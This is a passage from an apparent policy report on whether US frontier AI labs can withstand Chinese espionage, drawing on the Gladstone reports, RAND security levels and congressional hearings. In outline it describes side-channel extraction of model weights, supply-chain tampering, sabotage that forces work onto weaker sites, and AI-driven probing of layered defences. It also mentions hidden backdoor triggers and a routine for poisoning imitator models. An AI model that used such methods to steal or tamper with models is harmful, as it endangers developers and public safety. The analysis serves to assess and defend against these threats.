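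Other specialists were worried about code that the labs don't write themselves. AI researchers build on open-source software libraries, and a single corrupted library can reach many companies at once. A cybersecurity specialist with experience of state operations described "at least several incidents" in which foreign intelligence services or accidents had compromised libraries that leading labs use. He didn't say which incidents were deliberate, and he identified no lab that had lost anything. The report says hostile states almost certainly also hold zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A former cyber operator from the Israeli military said that nobody was even trying to build a set of software that was secure from end to end.

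Several researchers among the report's sources said that security at the frontier labs had improved "somewhat" over the past year, though it remained completely inadequate against a state. Edouard Harris told the podcast that the situation had been "truly catastrophically bad" at the time of the State Department work and was still really bad. The improvement matters for the OpenAI story and others like it because much of the testimony comes from former staff, who may not know how a lab's defences have changed since they left.

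Harris and Harris write that if someone stole the weights, the lab would immediately lose any lead it had gained in pretraining, the long and costly first stage of building a model. The thief could even move ahead, because he would have the lab's discoveries as well as his own and could spend the money he had saved on improving the stolen model. They allow one partial exception. A model can often give better answers if it uses more computing power on each question, so a lab with more chips than the thief could still get more out of the same weights.

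### Ten minutes and ten times the efficiency

Some lab secrets can be stolen without taking a file. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual algorithmic insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes (five in a later chapter). Harris and Harris report this as what the researchers they interviewed "generally believe", without giving a number. They note that Aschenbrenner had made the same claim. He had worked at OpenAI, so he and the interviewees may have been repeating a view common inside the labs.

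The 2025 report uses hypothetical figures to illustrate the value of a stolen training insight. Suppose a model at the level of o3, an advanced OpenAI model at the time, costs $10 billion to train with publicly known methods, including the cost of building the data centre. A stolen insight that makes training ten times more efficient cuts the computing power needed to a tenth. If the total cost falls in proportion, the thief pays $1 billion and saves $9 billion.

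The insight saves the full $9 billion only for someone who hasn't yet built the data centre and can now build one a tenth of the size. If he has already spent $8 billion of the $10 billion on buildings and chips, it can save him at most nine-tenths of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.8 billion. He would probably do better to keep the whole cluster running and train a much stronger model, as if he had ten times as many chips. US export controls prevent China from buying the best chips freely, so this might be worth more to China than the money.

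A tenfold gain from one insight would also be exceptional. RAND's second team cites a threefold yearly improvement in methods, and at that rate the entire field needs a little over two years to become ten times more efficient. A few ideas account for a large part of progress, so the researchers could be right about "some" insights, but few secrets overheard at a party would be worth two years of the whole field's progress.

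As proof that such ideas exist, the authors cite DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly in December 2024. They write that three conceptually simple techniques raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold. They don't explain what they are comparing it with, and the techniques do rather different things:

- DeepSeekMoE divides the network into many specialised parts and uses only some of them for each word fragment, so that about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the learned numbers) are active at a time. This saves a great deal of computation in training.
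- Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model has to keep in memory about the text so far. Its main benefit comes when people run the finished model, not when the company trains it.
- Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict more than one word fragment ahead, so that it learns more from the same text.

DeepSeek's technical report on the model doesn't attribute a tenfold gain in training efficiency to these three techniques. Comparing the model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from the same year, does give a figure of about that size. Meta used about 30.8 million GPU-hours for training and DeepSeek used about 2.8 million, or eleven times fewer. But this comparison includes everything the two companies did differently, including their data, DeepSeek's use of less precise but faster arithmetic, and a lot of careful engineering. Meta had also chosen not to divide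 its network into specialised parts, although the general idea had been public for years. The example therefore supports the claim that better methods can together save a rival most of the computing time, but it doesn't show that one idea, passed on in ten minutes, can do so.

Harris and Harris also list DeepSeek among the companies that may have received stolen American secrets. But in a different footnote, they cite its V3 model and the successor, R1, as clear signs that China is making significant independent progress. Both could be true, since a company can invent some methods and receive others. However, if Chinese engineers can find tenfold improvements on their own, a stolen method gives them a shorter advantage, and a strong Chinese model is poor evidence of theft.

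The listener would also still have to turn the explanation into a working system. The ten-minute claim applies only to an expert who has the staff and chips to try the idea, which makes it most plausible for China, the report's main concern.

If a secret is short enough to explain in conversation, labs need to protect their offices as well as their servers. The authors warn that spies with directional or laser microphones could easily listen in on labs in crowded city districts, where the spies' activity would blend into ordinary business. They don't report that anyone has caught a spy doing this at a lab.

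### What could leak from a data centre

Besides people, Harris and Harris are concerned about the machines in the data centres that store the weights. In a side-channel attack, a spy recovers information from a computer's physical traces, such as its power use, electromagnetic emissions or vibrations. Harris and Harris acknowledge the usual view that these signals carry too little information to copy a model. At a thousand bits a second, leaking a single terabyte would take about 250 years. But a short encryption key could leak in less than a second, and it might unlock the weights for someone who had another way to copy them.

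Harris and Harris think the usual view may be out of date. They "assess that it is plausible" that some hostile states can extract weights directly through side channels, "under certain conditions". The sentences that might justify this are redacted. They do share one example, a live demonstration they saw in which an attacker reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it.

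The demonstration is evidence, because the authors watched it, but it falls well short of the claim. An architecture is a brief description of how a network fits together, while the weights of a frontier model are hundreds of billions of numbers or more. A large cluster is also a much noisier target than one machine running a small model. Later accounts dropped the report's careful wording. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, recounted the demonstration and then described "much stronger" attacks as available, without the report's qualifier "plausible".

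Harris and Harris also write that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for many key components, some of which an attacker could alter for surveillance or sabotage. Most of their examples, such as electrical transformers, concern sabotage. The example most relevant to theft is the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It works even when the server is switched off, and it can read the firmware that connects the hardware to the operating system. The passage on what a spy could do with control of the chip is redacted.

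About 70% of these controllers come from ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, so the fear is that Chinese agents might infiltrate it. The report says "we should expect" ASPEED to be a target already, but describes no case of a controller being found altered. It makes a similar argument about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. In TSMC's case, the report cites a history of trade secrets passing to a Chinese rival, and infers that the company is probably full of Chinese spies today.

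The report argues that inspecting equipment when it arrives would help, but not enough against a country that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told the authors that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part, a standard he took from programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Data centre operators told them that some components have no supplier outside China, so nobody could currently meet that standard at any price.

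### How long proper security would take

Harris and Harris measure all this against RAND's levels, and their interviewees were pessimistic about the two levels meant for states.

| Judgement in the 2025 report | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The next generation of models could already need SL4 | An AI security expert who often works with frontier labs |
| SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment" | The same expert |
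| SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres built from the ground up | The same expert, with several specialists in physical and personnel security |
| Nobody can upgrade an existing site to the level required | Several research teams, as a preliminary conclusion |
| Even people who have read RAND's study underestimate how hard SL5 is | A former cyber operative of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service |
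| Current computing clusters are "not even close" to SL5 | A cyber operative |

The estimate for SL4 therefore comes from one person. If he was right, a lab that began work when the report came out in April 2025 could not have finished before October 2026, and might have needed until spring 2027 or longer. He expected the models that needed this protection to arrive before it was ready. During that gap, a standard operation by a leading intelligence service would have a good chance of success. His minimum assumed "current conditions", so a lab with government help might have moved faster.

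More people supported the view that SL5 requires new buildings. Defending against side channels means keeping servers well away from the inner and outer walls, and a finished hall may not have the space. Shielding, isolated networks and trusted components also have to be part of the design. Manufacturers were already finalising the chips that would fill data centres from 2026, and the authors doubted that secure versions would be ready in time without very large government incentives.

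Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that no one can bring up to the necessary standard. Harris and Harris thought that the most advanced sites then under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, probably had the same weaknesses. In 2024, RAND had said that SL5 was out of reach because the equipment it required did not yet exist. Harris and Harris go further, arguing that the buildings of 2025 may have no room for that equipment even once it exists.

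The intelligence officials interviewed for the report also disputed RAND's boundary between SL3 and SL4, which separates criminal gangs from state services. They said states often train or support such gangs and share techniques with them. A lab that aims only to stop criminals may therefore face state methods. If so, even a company that doesn't consider itself a target for China needs many of the SL4 measures.

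### Why sabotage leads to theft

Harris and Harris argue that protection against theft, which is all that RAND's levels measure, is not enough in a race, because an attacker who can't steal from a secure site can force the work to move elsewhere.

Even a perfectly secure data centre protects a lab's best model only while the site keeps working. A rival state that can't reach the weights can disable the site instead. The lab must then either stop work, which lets the rival pull ahead, or move to another data centre that wasn't designed to resist a state, where the rival can steal the weights.

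The argument depends on sabotage being much easier than theft, and the evidence for this comes from a site visit. A former special forces operator estimated that a strike on one key component could cost less than $20,000. The data centre's head of security told the visitors that recovery would take a year, or at least six months. The authors valued the facility at $2 billion and put the cost of fixing the vulnerability at a few hundred thousand dollars. They withheld the method of attack. Both men knew their subjects well, but neither had tested his estimate.

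Harris and Harris admit that the reasoning fails outside a race, a point they credit to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. A lab under no pressure could stop work after an attack, keep a copy of the weights somewhere safe and wait for repairs. A lab in a race could avoid the dilemma with a second site as secure as the first, but at SL5 that would mean building the most difficult kind of data centre twice.

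The 2025 report also predicts that theft and sabotage will be combined at the end of the race, with theft coming first. National security professionals, many with intelligence experience, described a scenario in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence and China, which has been watching, copies what it needs. China then quietly disrupts the lab's work in ways that look like ordinary technical trouble, while Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence. Some of these professionals, including former National Security Agency officers, considered this the most likely outcome if nothing changed. The scenario is a forecast, but it explains why the report insists that the United States has no real lead until it has secured its labs.

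Before publication, the brothers told Perrigo about two past attacks they had learned of in conversations with national security officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a top US technology company. The other was a failed attack on a particular component of a similar data centre, which would have put the whole site out of action for months if it had succeeded.

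Neither incident appears in the readable parts of the report, though the redacted passages may describe them. The account of the successful theft is the authors' most direct claim of a break-in involving AI infrastructure, and it came from people who could plausibly have known about one. But Perrigo's article gives no date, company or attacker for either incident, and doesn't attribute them to China. The stolen property could have been a model's weights, a chip layout or a customer's files, and its owner could have been a frontier lab's parent company or a cloud provider with thousands of other clients.

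## What congressional commissions and committees have found

Congress could check much of what Gladstone's sources alleged, because its committees can demand a company's records, question executives under oath and hear classified evidence. Since November 2024 the USCC and three House committees (Homeland Security, Intelligence, and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party) have looked at Chinese efforts to acquire American AI. But most of their work is about chips, data and Chinese products, and they have published much less about how well the labs guard their secrets.

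### The Commission's annual reports

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made its best-known proposal on AI in its November 2024 annual report. The report's *Recommendations* call on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. As one step, the commission proposed giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts, with associated funding.

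The Manhattan Project proposal is a recommendation about speed and does not assess how secure the labs are. According to The Decoder, the same report also proposed measures against industrial espionage, including stricter approval of Chinese investment in American biotech companies, limits on importing some Chinese technologies, and a ban on Chinese investors taking board seats in strategic sectors. These measures might keep investors off company boards, but they wouldn't stop an engineer from copying files. The Manhattan Project proposal supports Harris and Harris's view that Washington takes AGI seriously, but not their claim that China has penetrated the labs.

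The USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) draws on six public hearings and 50 expert witnesses. The topics the Commission lists for it include space, supply chains, manufacturing and electrification, but not lab security. A classified annex may contain more on lab security. It holds one of the ten priority recommendations, on the race in advanced technologies including AI, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The annex could contain evidence of spying on labs or be entirely about chips, so nobody without a clearance can use it as evidence either way.

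Commissioners Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller described the commission's usual method in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Each year, the commission holds about six hearings, each chaired jointly by a Republican and a Democrat. Commissioners also talk to senior officials, and staff turn this into a report of some 800 pages. This method works well for collecting expert opinion, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether someone has copied a file from a company's server.

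The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, covers AI at greater length. One of its ten chapters covers how China collects, steals and buys data, and another covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to weights. The findings that reached the press were about hardware. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, lists the Chinese military's pursuit of Nvidia's best chips and Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in countries like Malaysia. The Commission judged that China still had far less computing power than the US, mainly because of export restrictions. That gap gives China a stronger motive to steal training methods, but it isn't evidence that China has stolen them.

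### Andrew Lohn's testimony

The Commission's most direct public evidence on the labs came from its 30 April 2026 hearing, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (USCC, 2026), which covered China's pursuit of data in general. Miller opened with the 2015 theft of personnel records on 22.5 million Americans and with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had spent years attacking US government agencies. The seven witnesses came from universities, consultancies, a research laboratory and a cyber company, and none worked for a frontier lab.

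Andrew Lohn leads a small team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His written statement, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), describes American AI developers as often "relative upstarts who have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage campaigns". They also make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. Lohn's description of inexperience suits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google, which lost intellectual property to Chinese hackers in 2009 in Operation Aurora, which Lohn mentions. He presents inexperience only as a reason to think a lab is exposed.

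He is more original on China's motives. He argued that China had limited reason to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because the best models had become useful for cyberattack and defence. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so a Chinese agency would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The companies also knew of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Unlike stolen weights or training methods, a list of these flaws could be used without a data centre.

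Lohn also called China's incentives "mixed" and gave reasons why it might hold back. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, whatever the cost, whereas China, in his view, is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough. China blocks American AI services, and at the time of the hearing it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Chinese leaders may fear that the US would cut off the supply in a crisis, or that developers have hidden triggers in their models.

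Some of these reasons would do little to deter espionage. A government that refuses to depend on an American service may still want a stolen copy of the model, which the provider can't switch off. Fear of hidden triggers is a stronger deterrent, since a stolen model might still contain any that its developer planted. So is having models that are good enough, because a country that doesn't need the best model has less to gain from stealing it.

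Lohn said China had recruited and coerced AI researchers, smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips, and used distillation, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all accused it of. He did not name any researcher who had been a spy or any lab that hackers had broken into. His footnotes cite only public sources: news stories, company posts, academic papers and government press releases. He left open how much of China's progress is the result of theft.

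He was blunter in his oral statement, telling the commissioners that China was "aggressively stealing all aspects of AI technology". But he supported this with the same three examples, so the quote alone overstates what his evidence shows.

Lohn mentioned only one loss from inside a lab, a leak of Anthropic's code, which he thought Chinese engineers would have combed through. The code included a routine that Anthropic used to poison models trained to copy its own. Lohn didn't attribute the leak to a foreign service.

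Lohn also raised a problem with the upper levels of RAND's scale, which depend on independent layers of defence because an attacker may get through some layers but not all. He argued that this approach fails against an AI attacker that probes continuously and learns where the weaknesses are. He cited an operation, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. He said AI might also let China go after more targets at once, which matters because RAND assumes that states reserve their biggest operations for a handful. He added that the danger was so far "more hypothetical than realized", and that most major intrusions had come from lapses such as default passwords.

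Joseph Lin, who runs the cyber company Twenty, told the USCC that China's hacking now involves contractors, hackers for hire and brokers who sell access to networks, as well as its military and intelligence services. His account supports the intelligence officials who, in Gladstone's 2025 report, objected to RAND's distinction between criminal gangs and states.

In his written statement, Lohn suggested that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to order AI companies to adopt security measures, "or at least to report breaches". He considered the reporting rules in the California and New York laws generic. A specific duty to report would give Congress a record of break-ins kept by the companies that suffered them, which a panel of outside experts can't provide.

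### The Commission staff's other explanation

The Commission's own staff had recently explained much of China's progress differently. In *Two Loops*, a paper dated 23 March, Luong (2026) asks how Chinese companies came so close to the American frontier with so much less computing power. The largest American training run in her comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Yet in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index of performance, at a quarter of the price.

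Luong attributes this largely to openness. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, so other developers adopt and improve them, and the labs learn from the results. By her count, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A chip shortage also pushed Chinese engineers to find methods that needed less computing power, and the state supported their work. DeepSeek's R1 model made networks with specialised parts popular among developers of large open models, and the design is now standard for leading models everywhere.

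This account is another reason not to treat a strong Chinese model as evidence of theft. It can't rule theft out, though, because a published method doesn't show where the idea came from. Luong also leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it by a lack of chips.

She also notes that American labs have strong commercial reasons to keep their training know-how, infrastructure designs and data mixtures secret, a motive that the 2024 assessment played down.

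### The Select Committee's report and hearings

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. The committee accused the company of building its models partly by distilling American ones, and criticised how it handled users' data and obtained its chips. Even if DeepSeek did distil American models, that doesn't show that a spy got inside a lab.

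A year later, on 16 April 2026, the committee held a public hearing on how China obtains American AI. Quaggin (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that lawmakers and witnesses accused China of buying "what they can" and stealing "what they cannot". The hearing also included criticism of Washington for immigration and research policies that might be holding back American innovation.

Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" that hoped to overtake the US by 2030, and described an escalating, state-backed campaign of theft. The institute makes the argument at greater length in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, which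 divides the campaign into distillation, direct theft, sabotage and steps towards nationalisation, and claims that Chinese developers would have fallen "irrecoverably behind" without it.

That makes two claims that are hard to prove. The first is that the Communist Party's security apparatus supports and contributes to the campaign. Proving this would take something like evidence of orders, money or personnel, because a Chinese company that distils an American model to save money may be acting for itself. The second is that China would be hopelessly behind without theft. Proving that would take some estimate of what its engineers could have done alone.

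Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, gave a rather different account at the same hearing. He said the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones. He said Chinese labs had made efficiency gains of their own, and he described distillation as one more way to make progress. He also said Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and are not aiming for AGI.

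Chan's explanation is easier to check because the Chinese labs have published much of the engineering he describes. But he and Mahmood disagree about why Chinese models are good, and settling that wouldn't tell us how secure American labs are. Undetected spies could be working at OpenAI even if Chan is right about the engineering. The campaign Mahmood describes could be real and have had its biggest successes through ordinary customer accounts.

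The House Select Committee on China held another hearing on the subject, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, on 25 June 2026. Its witnesses were a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the head of the group State Armor, and the president of Asian Americans Advancing Justice. Again, none came from a frontier lab.

### The House Intelligence Committee

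The House Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies most likely to know about a Chinese operation against a lab. On 21 July 2026 it held a wide-ranging open hearing that touched on protecting AI companies and also covered drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence operations. The hearing's title, as given in Jones's *25 Years After 9/11*, ends with "Confronting the Next Generation of Threats".

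Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, complained that counterintelligence had fallen far behind because its resources were diverted to counterterrorism after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets now include many more private companies. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, added that many individual states are badly equipped to track Chinese spying.

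The headline of Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) goes further than the testimony in the article. The witnesses are well informed and probably right about what China wants, but none of them is reported as describing an actual operation against a lab. The examples of past theft involve military aircraft, and the recent accusations against Chinese AI companies are about distillation.

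David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, also testified to the committee about AI and counterintelligence. He must have appeared at a later session, because his statement, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, refers to a power fault in Virginia on 22 July as a past event.

Feith opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China's army uses a frontier model "stolen from a compromised American AI lab". He says that pieces of every part of this scenario have already happened. He lists three threats to the labs: distillation, insiders and cyber penetration. He cites a White House statement of April 2026 about distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. His example of an insider is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. He gives no example of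 cyber penetration, the threat closest to his opening scenario.

Feith argues that labs face opponents with intelligence and capabilities "that no private company can match", and that the government should share classified warnings with them and help vet their staff. He also says that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a start-up becomes important enough for China to target, and often finds out only after an intrusion. If so, the government may also be missing cases. Feith recalls that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which is an awkward precedent for the programme the USCC wants.

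His example about data centres is firmer. In 2024, during a commercial dispute, the Chinese manufacturer Deye showed that it could remotely disable its inverters (devices that convert electric current) in other countries. Gladstone's sabotage argument depends on Chinese-made equipment allowing this kind of access. However, the case involved inverters rather than servers, and disabling an inverter doesn't give anyone a model's weights.

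### The joint investigation of 2026

From April to November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China ran the most thorough congressional inquiry so far. Its main subject was the claim in the title of the accompanying 20 November press release, the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen compare Chinese open models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, cheap and useful products that Americans came to depend on before Washington acted.

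The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. A classified annex accompanies the published text.

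The committees took evidence in secret and talked to the labs. But the three companies they name as recipients of document requests are businesses that might use Chinese models, rather than labs at risk of Chinese theft. With a similar request to OpenAI, the committees could have checked the former researcher's account of two security flaws there.

The finding that comes closest to describing theft is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models." In their foreword, the chairmen say federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. They also say Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. The phrase refers to the abilities of AI models, copied through their answers, rather than to secret files.

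The finding is hard to reconcile with Luong's paper of eight months earlier. The committees had access to secret briefings and to the developers, who can see suspicious accounts in their logs, so they may well know more about distillation than she did. But the developers are also the alleged victims, and they compete with cheap Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in persuading Congress that their rivals cheat. Neither point establishes the amount meant by "much". To estimate that, someone would have to compare a Chinese model trained on American outputs with a similar one trained without them.

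The chairmen also report that the gap can close quickly. In September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In April, Lohn had named Mythos as something China would have to steal. If Zhipu developed this ability independently, stealing Mythos in April would have gained China less than half a year in this one skill. We can't determine from the test score alone whether Zhipu used independent research, distillation or theft, because any of them could lead to the same score.

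### Who cites whom

There are so many hearings and reports that it is easy to count the same accusation more than once. Most of the evidence they have in common is about distillation, and much of it originally came from the American companies.

| Who told Congress or the public | Among the sources cited | Where that evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn | Accusations by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The three companies |
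| Mahmood | OpenAI's memo to the Select Committee, February 2026 | OpenAI |
| America First Policy Institute | The Select Committee's DeepSeek report, April 2025 | The committee itself |
| Chan | Anthropic's account of distillation | Anthropic |
| Feith | The White House statement of April 2026; the Ding verdict | Unpublished government information; a criminal trial |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Federal investigations, classified briefings, talks with frontier developers | Government agencies and the companies |

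Part of the chain of citations is circular. The Select Committee accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025. Mahmood's institute cited the committee's report in its own paper, and in 2026 Mahmood testified before the same committee. He also cited a memo that OpenAI had sent to the committee. OpenAI's complaint in that memo may be accurate, but Mahmood's repeating it to the committee doesn't make it better supported.

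The White House statement could be separate confirmation if intelligence agencies detected the proxy accounts themselves, or it could rest on what the companies told the government. Feith reports only that the White House "said it had information", which fits either case. The Ding verdict is independent of the companies' complaints about distillation because a jury heard the evidence, but it concerns one employee at one company.

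Neither Lohn nor Feith mentions Gladstone's reports, so their concern about the labs doesn't appear to be a repetition of Gladstone's. Two specialists reaching a similar concern from public sources lends some support to the claim that the labs are exposed. But neither says that a Chinese agent or hacker is inside every frontier lab, so they add no support for that claim beyond Gladstone's anonymous interviews.

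## How the labs and the government replied

Most known replies to Gladstone are a sentence or two that a company or agency gave a reporter. If a lab denies a charge, an investigator could later prove the denial false, but a general assurance that the lab is careful doesn't answer the charge. We can infer almost nothing from silence, because companies ignore reporters for many reasons.

The table lists the replies that TIME, The Washington Times and Perrigo reported. No lab's reply denies that Chinese intelligence has agents or access inside the company.

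| Date | Who | Claim | Reply | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | State Department | The 2024 assessment as a whole | None, after several requests | No answer |
| June 2024 | Google DeepMind | Weak security across the labs | It takes security seriously | General assurance |
| June 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weak security across the labs | None | No answer |
| June 2024 | State Department | Weak security across the labs | Gladstone is "just one of many sources" | Neither endorsement nor denial |
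| April 2025 | OpenAI | Two flaws that exposed its model weights | The claims "appear outdated" | Denial about the present only, plus a general assurance |
| April 2025 | White House | The 2025 report as a whole | None | No answer |

### What the labs told reporters

In June 2024, Google DeepMind responded to the Harris brothers' stories about laptops in coffee shops and a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft. The Washington Times reported that the company said it took security seriously, but the statement the newspaper quoted was about safety, which the company called "a core element of our work". In this field, safety usually means keeping AI from doing harm, not keeping intruders out. The rest of the statement was about following the company's AI principles and sharing its best research practices with the industry.

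Google DeepMind could have given a more specific answer. In 2023, before Gladstone went public, it had told House lawmakers that it was rethinking how it published and shared its work because of concerns about how China would use it. A source close to those lawmakers, who had met the company at its UK headquarters, told the newspaper that its researchers seemed more focused on research security than academics were. But this concerned published research, and doesn't show whether a spy could copy the work the company kept private.

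OpenAI didn't reply in 2024, but it did in 2025, when Perrigo reported a former researcher's account of two flaws in its systems. A spokesperson said it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", but that they appeared outdated and didn't reflect the company's current practices. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had a rigorous security programme, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee.

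This reply comes closest to a denial, but the spokesperson didn't say that the flaws had never existed or that nobody had used them. The answer is also a little odd, since someone who can't tell which flaws a claim refers to can't be sure that engineers have fixed them. Perhaps the spokesperson assumed that anything a former employee knew must be old, or recognised the flaws and preferred not to confirm them. Oversight by a board committee doesn't show that the security programme is strong enough to stop a state.

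Perrigo reports no reply from any other lab, although the 2025 report alleges that all of them have been penetrated. Neither his article nor the one in The Washington Times mentions asking Meta or xAI for comment, so nothing can be inferred from their absence from the table.

Even a sincere denial would have been weak evidence that a lab had no spy inside. If, as RAND says, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, the lab might have had a spy it hadn't found. Its lawyers would probably also warn against a flat denial that a later discovery could disprove.

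### A better defence than the labs gave

The labs could make a stronger case than their spokespeople did, and they could take much of it from Gladstone's own text.

The labs could start by pointing out that a charge against an unnamed company is hard to answer. The brothers wouldn't name the labs in June 2024, so a company that got a call from a reporter couldn't know whether the people with the laptops worked for it or for a competitor. The 2025 report does name OpenAI, but it gives no dates for the two flaws and blacks out what the first one allowed users to do. OpenAI can't prove that it has fixed the flaws if nobody will tell it where they were.

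This objection is weaker for the second flaw, which OpenAI could look for on its own Slack. The labs also had some opportunity to give their side. Harris and Harris count lab executives among the people they interviewed, and Jeremie Harris toured at least one lab during the earlier investigation. (On that tour a researcher discreetly took him aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research, which was presumably not the message management had in mind.)

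Harris and Harris acknowledge that "most" US frontier labs had improved their security somewhat since the 2024 assessment, which gives some support to OpenAI's complaint about outdated claims. But this doesn't show that any particular lab had improved, and they thought even the better-secured labs would fail to resist a determined state.

The best argument in the labs' defence is that the government knows things they don't. Harris and Harris write that hostile states use methods more advanced than labs, chip designers or data centre companies "can know". They say the labs don't get regular threat intelligence from the national security agencies, so they "can't make the right decisions about security". They also say that only agencies with access to secret information can find and fix the most serious weaknesses in data centres. If so, a lab that failed to prepare for a classified technique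 was not careless, because it would have had to guess what the technique was.

This excuse applies to exotic methods, such as side-channel attacks or tampered components, but not to a flaw that the company's own testers have reported or to employees who tell their friends about training runs. A lab doesn't need a secret briefing to deal with those, and much of what RAND recommends for its lower security levels has been ordinary advice in the computer industry for years.

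Harris and Harris also concede that the labs are right to worry about security slowing their research. They think falling behind China because security rules slowed American researchers would be just as bad as falling behind because China stole their work. An executive who rejected a measure as too slow could quote that passage in his defence, but he would still have to show that he had weighed the risk of theft at all, which the former OpenAI researcher doubted.

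### Anthropic's promises about state attackers

Anthropic didn't answer The Washington Times, but it has since published a good deal about what its security is supposed to stop. Its main document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, written in September 2023, relied on "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of model weights, if a model's capabilities passed a set threshold.

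The stricter safeguards that matter here are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic (2026), in its log of changes to the policy, keeps a list from October 2024 of what it planned to do at that level, with a note that the descriptions were non-binding. The plans included:

- temporary access to the weights, with the approval of another employee, in place of permanent access
- research tools that don't expose the weights directly
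- fake model weights as bait for intruders
- sweeps of offices for listening devices
- a formal insider-threat programme.

Several of these measures would address weaknesses that Gladstone described six months later. For example, sweeping for bugs would help prevent eavesdropping on researchers, and requiring a colleague's approval makes it harder for one person to take the weights alone.

But the ASL-3 standard did not fully cover the threat that worried Gladstone most. On 14 May 2025, about three weeks after the 2025 report, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. The previous version had explicitly excluded only *highly sophisticated* state-compromised insiders. An employee who copies files because China's security ministry is threatening his family is a state-compromised insider, even if he has no special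 skill as a spy.

Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its log entry doesn't mention Gladstone. The company may have been correcting a promise it couldn't keep. Either way, Anthropic did not claim that its standard for protecting its most capable models would stop the kind of theft that the 2025 report described in most detail.

The policy changed much more in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic justified the new version by citing a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that paused to improve its safeguards would fall behind and might leave the lead to less responsible rivals.

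Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and protection against states falls mostly in the second category. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. For the second threshold, the policy specifically mentions teams backed by "top-tier states".

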